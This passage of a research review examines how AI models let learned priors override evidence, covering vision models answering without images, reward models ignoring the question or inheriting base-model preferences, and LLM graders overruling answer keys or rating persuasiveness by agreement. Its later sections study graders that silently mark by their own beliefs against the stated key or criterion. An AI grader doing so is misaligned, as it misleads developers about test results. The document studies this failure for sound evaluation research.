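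Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of two open-weight models to recognise answers that closely matched what the model said without the image. To rule out differences in subject matter, they compared paraphrases of the same question about the same picture. The classifiers were right 72–75% of the time on VQA-RAD and 57–68% on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, where chance is 50%.

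In one of the models, reading a VQA-RAD question made the correct answer less probable on average, while reading a question from either of the other two benchmarks made it more probable. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore hypothesize that models answer from the text when it is informative and otherwise construct a false image internally. Their labels are a weak point because a model may give the same answer with and without the image when the picture confirms what the text suggested.

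### Removing the questions that need no image

B-Clean first runs every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images. It then removes each question that at least one model answered correctly and scores all the models on the rest with the images restored. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and discards any remaining questions it can answer. Asadi and colleagues skipped that step, but the first filter alone left only 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

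Guessing accounts for much of this. If three models each picked at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would remove all of those. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, so the models did better than chance, but many of the removed questions may have needed the image. Each added model makes the problem worse. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to five models, it flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, and pure guessing would have flagged 70%. The rate was lower partly because the models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. On open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the rule flagged 17.5%.

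The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The procedure keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone, so it favours questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer or whose answer key is mistaken. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating the scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models outside the set.

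Even the comparison within the set is less informative than it looks. The reported rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but in both cases only second and third place switched. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro's new lead over GPT-5.1 is about five questions.

### Whether a mirage is prior dominance

Prior dominance requires an input that supports a different output, and a missing X-ray provides no evidence about anyone's lungs. The weight *a* therefore makes no difference. More weight on the image would correct the answer about the five-legged horse, but a model that gave every image its full weight could still produce the same false report about a missing X-ray. That mistake comes earlier, when the model fails to detect that no image was provided.

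The strongest models can usually tell that something is wrong with the image when asked directly, but they often do not check. When Miah and colleagues told models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted only 15% of the unsuitable images and GPT-5.4 24%. This is evidence against prior dominance about whether an image exists, in which a model's expectation that a question about "this X-ray" comes with an X-ray overrides the absence of visual tokens in the input. An expectation that strong should also make the model fail when asked directly. The argument is weaker for smaller models such as Llama-3.2-11B, which still accepted 79%.

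Training experiments also suggest that using images and noticing their absence are separate skills. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions with the correct images, its accuracy on such questions rose from 49% to 56%, but its mirage rate on blank and unrelated images rose from 45% to 96%. Some of the increase may come from learning to answer briefly, since an instruction to answer directly had a similar effect without training. Adding blank images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response, eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate on unrelated ones at 92%.

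Unrelated images come closer to prior dominance, because the model does receive a picture and the picture shows that the question does not apply. The clearest cases are those where the right image is present and contradicts the answer the model would give without it. *Seeing is Believing* tests this by first asking each model every question without the image, to find its prior, and then keeping only the questions it got wrong. With the image added, GPT-5.5 repeated its earlier wrong answer 26% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30% of the time.

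## Reward models that barely use the question and keep their base model's preferences

A reward model can make much the same mistake as a vision model that recognises a horse and answers "four" without counting its legs. Once it has learned what good answers usually look like, it may score a polished answer highly even if the answer doesn't fit the question. These faulty scores can then harm the models that developers train on them.

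### How a reward model learns

Developers usually replace the part of the base model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the resulting model on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a question, two answers and a label for the better answer, which may come from a person or another model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula:

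P(A is better than B | question) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers to that question. If the scores are 3 and 1, the model assigns an 88% probability to A being better. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer labelled as better, so it is 0.13 if that answer is A and 2.13 if it is B. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss.

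For mathematics, developers often use correctness labels instead. The score *r* is then the estimated probability that the solution is correct, and the loss is −log *r* for a correct solution and −log(1 − *r*) for an incorrect one.

Splitting the score into three parts helps to show what it should take from the question and what from the answer:

r(question, answer) = c(question) + s(answer) + m(question, answer)

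The first part, *c*, is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out when two answers are compared. The second, *s*, covers qualities visible in the answer alone, such as clear writing and correct arithmetic. The third, *m*, covers how well the answer matches the question. The question can therefore affect a comparison only through *m*. A reward model that had learned *s* but not *m* would always rank the same two answers in the same order, whatever the user had asked.

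Ordinary training data may do little to teach *m*. If the worse answer usually contains a visible mistake, *s* alone predicts most of the labels. Questions that give away their answers have a similar effect on vision models.

### Deleting, swapping and changing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much the question affects the scores reward models give to mathematics solutions. A language model wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem. Four open-weight reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters scored every solution before and after the researchers changed part of the input.

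One of their examples asks how many positive divisors 196 has (the answer is nine). In some runs they deleted the question, swapped it with another from the test, or changed its numbers, for instance from 196 to 200. In others they kept the question and cut the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

They first measured how far the score moved in either direction. Deleting the question moved it least, swapping questions moved it moderately, and changing the numbers moved it more. Cutting the second half of the solution often moved the score more than cutting the first half, and of all the cuts, leaving only the final answer moved it most.

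They also ranked the solutions to each problem by score and compared the rankings before and after each change using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Deleting the question preserved the ranking better than swapping it or cutting the first half of the solution, but it still reordered many solutions. The correlations after deleting it ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6 on the MATH500 benchmark and from roughly 0.55 to 0.75 on OlympiadBench. Some of this reordering probably made no practical difference, since most solutions to the MATH500 problems were correct and the order among correct solutions hardly matters.

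Best-of-N selection is a more practical test. A language model writes N solutions, the reward model scores them, and the researchers check whether the highest-scoring one is correct. The table shows the average percentage correct on four mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the solutions for the two Skywork reward models (N = 16), and the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B wrote them for the two Llama reward models (N = 8). An outcome model scores the whole solution, while a process model scores each step.

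| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | First half cut | Second half cut | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

The reward models kept most of their accuracy gains without the question. The Llama outcome model raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points with the question and by 7.4 points without it. For the larger Skywork model, the gains were 3.0 and 2.8 points.

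### Why the score can survive without the question

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem. However, a solution often restates its question. The solution in their divisor example begins by stating the task, which is to find the number of positive divisors of 196. Deleting the question then removes little information, so even a reward model that carefully checked every solution against its question would lose little. The removal test shows that the reward models could mostly do without the question, but they may still use it when it is there.

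The other changes show that they do use it. If the question asks about 200, the correct answer is 12, so a solution that ends in 9 is now wrong and its score should change.

In the Llama results with swapped questions, accuracy fell to 24.0% and 23.2%, close to the 24.8% without selection. A reward model that relied fully on the question would produce much the same result. After a swap, none of the solutions answers the question, so there is no good reason to prefer one, and selection should bring no benefit. Xu and colleagues, however, treat the drop as further evidence that reward models put coherence above understanding.

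Some of their other results do support the criticism. Swapping the question moved the score less than changing the numbers did, even though a swapped question makes the solution at least as wrong. The reward model seems to react more strongly to a conflicting number than to a completely different problem. The smaller Skywork model still achieved about half of its usual gain with swapped questions (1.0 of 2.1 points), which suggests that it was selecting partly on qualities of the solution alone, although differences this small may be noise.

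The results for bare final answers are harder to interpret. "9" is just as correct without the working, so a reward model that could solve the problem would still score it highly. But these reward models were trained on full solutions, so a number alone is an unusual input for them.

Malik and colleagues test more directly whether reward models use the question, in a part of their benchmark called Focus. The reward model chooses among four answers, one to the user's question and three to slightly different questions. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong answers cover its effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. Each answer would suit some question, so it is hard to pick the right one without using the question the user asked. The highest-scoring reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly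 98.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so at least some reward models can tell whether an answer is on topic.

### Freedom or love

Reward models also keep preferences from the language models they are built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) follows up a 2025 result by some of the same researchers. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models had been trained by the same developer on the same comparisons. The one built from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built from Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

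The new study covers ten leading open-weight reward models, four built from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3 models. It uses 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers grouped the answers using word lists from psychology for two broad values. *Agency* concerns individual goals, with words such as "success" and "capability", and *communion* concerns relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

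When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The group averages differed by 0.40–0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If both groups followed a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

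The contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" also makes the two families look more different than they are. Both favoured communion words over agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The reversal shows that the question affects these scores. A reward model that favoured certain words regardless of the question would rank them highly as both the best and the worst thing. Christian and colleagues found that pattern for some other values. Under both kinds of prompt, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. These differences look like preferences for the words themselves, the part of the score called *s*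 above.

### Tracing the preference to the base model

Christian and colleagues then recorded the probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, give to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The differences between the two language models matched those between the reward models, including the reversal for the worst thing. These differences appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier pretrained versions, so they existed before any reward training.

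The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model earns reward for high-scoring answers and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Working backwards gives the *implicit reward* that would turn model 1 into model 2:

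r(question, answer) = c(question) + k × log [P₂(answer | question) / P₁(answer | question)]

*k* is a positive constant, and *c* again does not affect which answer scores higher. In an invented example, Gemma (model 1) answers "Freedom" with 3% probability and Llama (model 2) with 30%, so the logarithm of Llama's probability divided by Gemma's is 2.3. For "Love" the probabilities are 60% and 20%, and the logarithm is −1.1. The reward that would turn this Gemma into this Llama therefore favours "Freedom".

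The ratio alone can mislead for tokens that neither model would use as an answer. If a meaningless fragment had a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama, the logarithm of the ratio would be 6.9, far higher than for "Freedom". To prevent this, Christian and colleagues multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then gets 0.38, "Love" gets −0.44 and the fragment gets almost exactly 0.

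To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority. The measure placed all ten among its highest-scoring tokens. When they compared the original Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens, and only a formatting symbol scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap mostly grew with model size.

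This reward describes how the two models differ, and neither was trained on it. The reward models built from them still differ in the same way.

### How much preference data reduces the difference

The ten reward models came from several developers and differed in their training, so Christian and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stayed about the same.

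The two models' rankings had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "families" and "compromises" and lowered "accuracy".

The researchers used a second dataset to vary the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shrank with more data, and they estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. This may not be enough for other base models. A reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons.

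A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's preferences. The controlled experiment used small models and one-word answers, so the figure of 100,000 is a rough guide at best.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models inherit a preference that affects how they rank full-length answers. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models built from Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank them. Tulu is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, itself built from Llama. Each group of reward models with the same base ranked answers from that base model, or from closely related models, higher than the other groups did. Because all groups ranked the same answers,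 differences in quality cannot explain the result.

The effect was slight, but it remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data. The data also mattered, as reward models trained on Tulu's comparisons, which include answers written by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on other data did.

The choice of base model can also affect how well a reward model works in training. Malik and colleagues used several reward models to train a Tulu model that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Nine Tulu-based reward models raised this to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built from Llama's instruction-following version scored better on benchmarks, but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The experiment does not show whether inherited preferences caused the difference.

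### A belief about facts and a taste in answers

Ranking "Love" above "Freedom" is better described as a *taste* than as a belief about the world. A taste here is a tendency to score one kind of answer above another, regardless of what the request calls for. No observation could show this ranking to be false, whereas a picture of a particular horse can contradict the expectation that it has four legs.

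A reward model that follows its own preference when scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing ever is not showing prior dominance, because the input supports no particular answer. The preference can still be a defect, because developers want the scores to reflect the preferences of the people who labelled the comparisons. If two reward models trained on identical comparisons disagree, the comparisons did not determine which answer should score higher, and at least one of the models may differ from what those people would choose.

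Prior dominance occurs when the request specifies what kind of answer is wanted, but the score still reflects the reward model's existing preferences. A request for a short answer, like an answer key, sets the standard for one case and is not evidence that short answers are better in general.

### When the request conflicts with the taste

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses 1,097 prompts to test whether reward models prefer the answer that suits the request, even when it conflicts with their usual taste. Language models wrote four answers to each prompt, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. Language models also wrote four new requests, designed so that each had a different best answer. In one example, all four answers explain armed robbery. The short, formal answer is best when the user wants a precise definition for legal documents, and the long, casual one is best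 when the user wants help with a safety workshop for teenagers.

A reward model with fixed preferences would pick the same answer for all four requests and be right once, scoring 25%. In comparisons of two answers, it would be right under one request and wrong under the other, scoring 50%. Random scores would give the same percentages on average. To distinguish fixed preferences from random scores, Zhou and Li also reworded each request twice and checked whether the ranking of the four answers stayed the same. Fixed preferences would always give the same ranking, but random scores would do so for all three wordings only about 0.2% of the time.

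The best of the 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, chose the right answer in 69.97% of two-answer comparisons. Each pair of answers appears under two requests, each favouring a different answer. A score of 70% therefore means that the model switched its preference correctly for at least 40% of the pairs and kept the same favourite for at most 60%. When choosing among all four answers, it was right 49.16% of the time. The highest score on that task was 49.27%, from a much larger language model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the answers.

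Two of the 24 models came close to having fixed preferences. Both were trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their score for an answer comes from the ratio of its probability after that training to its probability before it, as in the implicit-reward formula. They chose correctly in 54–55% of pairs and 30–31% of sets of four, only slightly more often than a model with fixed preferences would. But they gave identical rankings for all three wordings 56–59% of the time, so their scores were far from random.

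Part of the error may come from the test. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, other models filtered them, and people inspected a random 20%. The two requests about armed robbery are clearly different, but a preference for a loosely organised answer is harder to convey without naming it. Without human scores on the test, it is hard to tell how far above 70% a careful reader would get.

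Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, measured the effect of each model's own preferences. Their benchmark has 3,725 comparisons covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, each with a human-written criterion. In one comparison, two answers describe a gardening video, and the criterion asks for a clear order of events. One answer has more detail, and the other tells the events in a clearer order.

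The researchers first asked each model which answer it preferred without giving it the criterion. They called a comparison *invariant* if that preference matched the correct choice under the criterion, and *shifted* if it did not. When given the criterion, the models were less accurate on the shifted comparisons than on the invariant ones, by an average of 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

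Both are general-purpose models from 2024 that the researchers prompted to act as reward models, so the figures may not apply to current systems. The shifted comparisons may also be inherently harder, for example because the answers barely differ on the stated criterion. In that case, taste would explain only part of the drop.

Jin and colleagues also trained their own reward model with and without 69,000 comparisons that state in words what the user prefers. On benchmark comparisons with a clear winner, the model scored 73.68% when trained with them and 65.90% when trained without them. For text alone, the scores were 85.79% and 62.30%. The remaining 248,000 comparisons reflected only general preferences, so a reward model could do well on them by applying the same preferences every time. Part of the rigidity therefore probably comes from the training data, although removing the 69,000 comparisons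 also made the training set about a fifth smaller, which may also have lowered the scores.

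## Graders that overrule the answer key or the marking criterion

A grader with an answer key has a simpler task than a reward model that ranks two essays. It only has to decide whether a *candidate* answer from the model under test matches the key, which it can do without knowing the answer itself. But if it believes a different answer is correct, it may reject a candidate that matches the key, and anyone reading the results will think the model under test made a mistake.

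### The swapped-key experiment

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct keys with wrong ones. They drew 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. For each question, they prepared two full-sentence candidates, one with the original answer and one with the swapped answer. Thirteen graders marked both candidates against both keys.

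One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original key is Gianluigi Buffon, and the swapped key is Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The last column of the table shows how a grader would mark if it ignored the key and used its own knowledge.

| Key | Candidate | Right verdict | Verdict from knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | correct | correct |
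| Buffon | John | incorrect | incorrect |
| John | Buffon | incorrect | correct |
| John | John | correct | incorrect |

With the original key, the two ways of marking give the same verdicts. With the swapped key, they disagree every time. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate

accuracy gap = accuracy with original keys − accuracy with swapped keys

A grader that only compares the candidate with the key has a gap of 0. One that marks only from its own knowledge scores 100% with original keys and 0% with swapped ones, a gap of 100 points. A grader that rejects every candidate whenever the key looks false would get the third row right and the fourth wrong, for a gap of 50 points.

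The researchers chose the swapped keys in four ways. A *random* swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, which is how John replaced Buffon. For a *plausible* swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that a person might believe, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. A *popularity* swap inserted a very famous person (Elizabeth II) or an obscure one (Izumi Iimura). An *own-belief* swap used the grader's own answer as the key when that answer differed from the original key.

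### How far accuracy fell

The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points for three of the graders. With the original keys, all three were right at least 92% of the time on every dataset.

| Questions | Swap | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | random | 37.3 | 33.4 | 2.8 |
| NQ-Open | plausible | 13.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| SciQ | random | 48.7 | 59.8 | 2.3 |
| SciQ | plausible | 22.0 | 13.2 | 1.3 |
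| PopQA | random | 27.1 | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| PopQA | plausible | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| FreshQA | random | 32.8 | 26.2 | 2.4 |
| FreshQA | plausible | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The drops were largest on science questions. With random swaps, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are especially firmly fixed in models because they are precise and rarely change. The swaps may also be stranger in science, since a random scientific term may turn the candidate answer into nonsense, while a random person's name is still a sensible answer to a "who" question.

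GPT-4o and Llama failed in different ways. On the science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the candidates that matched the swapped key, but it correctly rejected 85.5% of the true answers that contradicted the key. A grader working from knowledge alone would have accepted those true answers, so GPT-4o did take the key into account. It seems to have required answers to be both true and in agreement with the key, which is impossible when the key is false. Llama came closer to grading from knowledge alone. It accepted 30.3% of the matching candidates and rejected only 42.1% of the true answers that contradicted the key.

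If a test had a false answer key, GPT-4o would fail nearly every model, whereas Llama would often reward a model for ignoring the key. GPT-5 accepted 98.8% of the matching candidates, and most of its few errors came from accepting true answers that it should have rejected.

The problem may not be disappearing, despite GPT-5's results. Reasoning versions of two other graders also had smaller gaps than their non-reasoning counterparts, but size alone did not help. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 30.4 for the 32-billion version. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, also had trouble setting its knowledge aside in a related task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told it to answer multiple-choice questions only from a supplied passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted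 its knowledge than when the passage agreed with that knowledge.

The size of the gap depends on the prompt as well as the grader. GPT-4o's gap on science questions was 48.7 points with a widely used grading prompt that OpenAI wrote for its SimpleQA benchmark, and 74.3 points with another published prompt.

### Evidence that knowledge causes the errors

The random swaps, which usually conflict more with the grader's prior knowledge, produced larger gaps than the plausible ones. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *ClashEval*, where models followed a document less often when its number was further from their own answer.

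Fame had a similar effect, with every grader showing a larger gap when the swapped key named a famous person. A model has a lot of information about Dwayne Johnson, and none of it indicates that he played the Elephant Man. It may have no information about Jeong Ji-u, so it has less basis for rejecting a key that names Jeong as the father of the politician Ramkarpal Singh. On FreshQA, the gap was smaller for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, presumably because models are less confident about the changing ones.

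GPT-4o sometimes wrote out the reason when asked to explain its verdict. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped key replaces the tiger Shere Khan with Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and that the candidate repeated it, then marked the candidate incorrect. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of reasoning in all 50 explanations they read. They picked these from cases that GPT-4o graded correctly without written reasoning and incorrectly with it, so the sample does not show how common such reasoning is.

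The own-belief swap tests whether the graders are simply bad at following instructions. When asked for a word that means the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", so that replaced the original key, "separationism". The grader still had to compare a sentence with a key that differed from the dataset's answer, using the same prompt and grades. If it could not follow instructions, it should have failed here too. Instead, the gap on NQ-Open nearly vanished, which suggests that the graders can do the comparison but go wrong when the key contradicts the answer they would give.

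The own-belief result is harder to interpret than it looks, because in this version the grader disagrees with the *original* key. If it always marked by its own beliefs, it would do badly with the original keys and well with the swapped ones, and the gap would be strongly negative. A gap near zero means the graders did about equally well with both keys. They may have weaker beliefs about questions they get wrong, or they may recognise the right answer when they see it.

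A grader's own answer is also usually plausible, and Llama's gap for plausible swaps on NQ-Open was already only 3.5 points. GPT-4o's gap was 13.0 points, so plausibility alone is unlikely to explain the change. It would be better to compare random and own-belief swaps on the same questions.

In ordinary use, most keys are correct and the conflict seldom arises. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a hand check of 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's ordinary verdicts found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key was written for a question about the cast of a film. The candidate explained that the children in the story have no names, which is a good answer to another reading of the question, and Gemini accepted it based on its own knowledge. One error in 30 verdicts gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

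### Whether a grader should reject a wrong key

One objection is that a grader is being sensible when it rejects a wrong key. A key that lists Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is almost certainly a data error, and a teacher who found it would not fail every pupil who wrote "Shere Khan". In the experiment, the grader is right about the facts every time, because the researchers made the keys false on purpose. The standard prompt also tells the grader to compare the candidate answer with a "gold target" without warning that the target may be false. When Lee and colleagues added that warning and told GPT-4o to use only the key, its gap on science questions shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 points.

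Graders do sometimes catch real mistakes in the answer key. In an example from *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, the key gave a weekday that was inconsistent with the dialogue. Two human markers judged the candidate wrong, but the LLM judge checked the dialogue, pointed out the inconsistency and accepted the candidate's answer of Saturday. Unlike GPT-4o's objection to Bing Russell, which came from memory, this verdict was based on evidence in the input, and anyone could check the reasoning.

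Outside the experiment, a grader's memory is less reliable for spotting errors in the key. When GPT-4o answered the 1,000 NQ-Open questions, it disagreed with the original key on 327. If 50 of the 1,000 keys were wrong and GPT-4o disagreed with all 50, the key would still be acceptable in 277 of the 327 disagreements, or 85%. A grader's disagreement with the key is therefore weak evidence that the key is wrong, unless the grader has another reason to be confident.

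The problem is worse when the key is newer than the grader's training data. A company may update its answer key after an election or a change of chief executive, while the grader's training data still names the previous office-holder. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on material from before 2024 to 48.74% on material from after 2025. A grader that relied on its training data instead of the key would mark down the models with the most current information. The FreshQA results are somewhat reassuring, because graders followed the key more readily on facts that change quickly.

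Other answer keys deliberately contradict real-world facts. FaithEval, as described in *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), includes a task that rewards models for following a supplied text even when it contradicts common knowledge. The vision tests with edited animals work in much the same way. If the picture shows a five-legged horse, the correct answer is five. A grader that expected four would make the error the test is meant to measure, and would mark down models that answered from the picture.

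Whether a supplied text should take priority depends on the task. Lai and Huang gave models questions with false news passages and compared two prompts. One told the models to resolve conflicts using the answer they believed. The other told them to check the passage but to answer from it or abstain. For events the models could have learned about in training, o4-mini gave the passage's false answer 33.9% of the time with the first prompt and 87.0% with the second. The task was to report what had really happened, so deferring to the passage led to more false answers. A grader's task is to judge whether an answer matches the key, even if the key is wrong.

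A verdict based on the grader's own beliefs also hides the disagreement. In *Task Matters*, a model had to answer whether a toothache can be treated at home, using a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The answer key was "Yes". The model repeated the passage, including its statement that most toothache can be treated at home. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The danger is worth reporting, but a developer who sees "incorrect" would wrongly conclude that the model failed to use the passage.

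That example came from a comparison of GPT-4o with human markers on 50 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans, compared with 0.90 between the humans. If the verdicts were evenly split, GPT-4o would have disagreed with a human marker on about five answers, and two humans would have disagreed on two or three, so the difference is suggestive at best.

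### When to report a suspected error

A grader can mark an answer by the key and separately note that the key may be wrong, instead of silently following a bad key or overruling it. The verdict then still shows whether the answer matches the key, and a person can correct the key and recalculate the scores. The note is most useful when the input itself contradicts the key, when the question has several good answers, or when the key conflicts with a stable fact and nothing suggests that the test is deliberately counterfactual. The grader should be slower to treat the key as wrong when the question is about recent events.

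Graders do not reliably write such notes, even when the prompt offers the option. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked graders to check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Each grader saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and, in some runs, a record of replacements with half the entries deleted. The graders relied too heavily on the incomplete record. On 24 answers where the relevant entry was missing, GPT-5.5 caught 23 errors without the record but only 9 with it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 without it and 1 with it.

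In another run, the graders could choose a code for a conflict between the record and the evidence. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 answers, and the other three graders rarely or never did. Those three made the opposite mistake from overruling a key, because they put too much trust in a record that was only evidence about which standards were in force.

A reference answer can likewise be only evidence of what is correct. A news article has many good summaries, so a sentence can be accurate without appearing in the reference summary. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that checked summaries against a reference instead of the article scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a "blind" judge, and it marked correct sentences as wrong. On 500 question-answer pairs, where the reference came closer to defining the right answer, balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 with no supporting material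 to 0.919 with the reference. A grader should therefore treat a reference as binding only when the task makes it the standard.

### Asked for persuasiveness, answering with agreement

A prompt can also state the marking criterion in words. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. The study used 27,756 arguments about 1,263 subjective, false or harmful claims. Some versions of the prompt told the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with the argument.

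Its simplest test uses *minimal pairs*, two statements that differ by as little as one word. A model rated "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" 6 out of 7. The model praised the second for relying on evidence and scientific consensus, although that sentence was the whole argument. Human raters gave both statements 1, since neither offers any support.

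All 15 models showed the bias. Under one of the prompts, models scored the negated versions of harmful claims higher than the originals, by an average of 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.51 for DeepSeek v3.2. Part of the gap may come from models giving dangerous advice low marks whatever the criterion. That would explain why the bleach cure scored 1, but not why its unsupported denial scored 6.

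The human ratings and the models' own explanations both count against the view that a true statement is more persuasive because readers who already accept it need no convincing. In 88% of the cases where a bare assertion had received a score of 5 or more, the model acknowledged that the argument lacked evidence but gave it a high score anyway. In another 11% it appealed to an unspecified consensus, and in 1% it invented a source. If these explanations are accurate, the models usually noticed the lack of evidence but did not lower the score as they should have.

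A difference in factual belief is unlikely to explain the scores for another pair of statements. Gemma-2-9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and "White people should be allowed to own property" a 1, on the grounds that the second perpetuates racism. Zahraei and colleagues link such results to safety training data. One dataset they examined had 42 examples in which a model should refuse claims of white superiority and none for claims of Black superiority. A model trained on such data may learn to react to the subject of a sentence before evaluating its claim.

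### Testing the cause with an invented person

To test whether learned beliefs cause the bias, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and further trained one version of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him. Because Anvik does not exist, no earlier knowledge could make one set of claims about him more accurate than the other.

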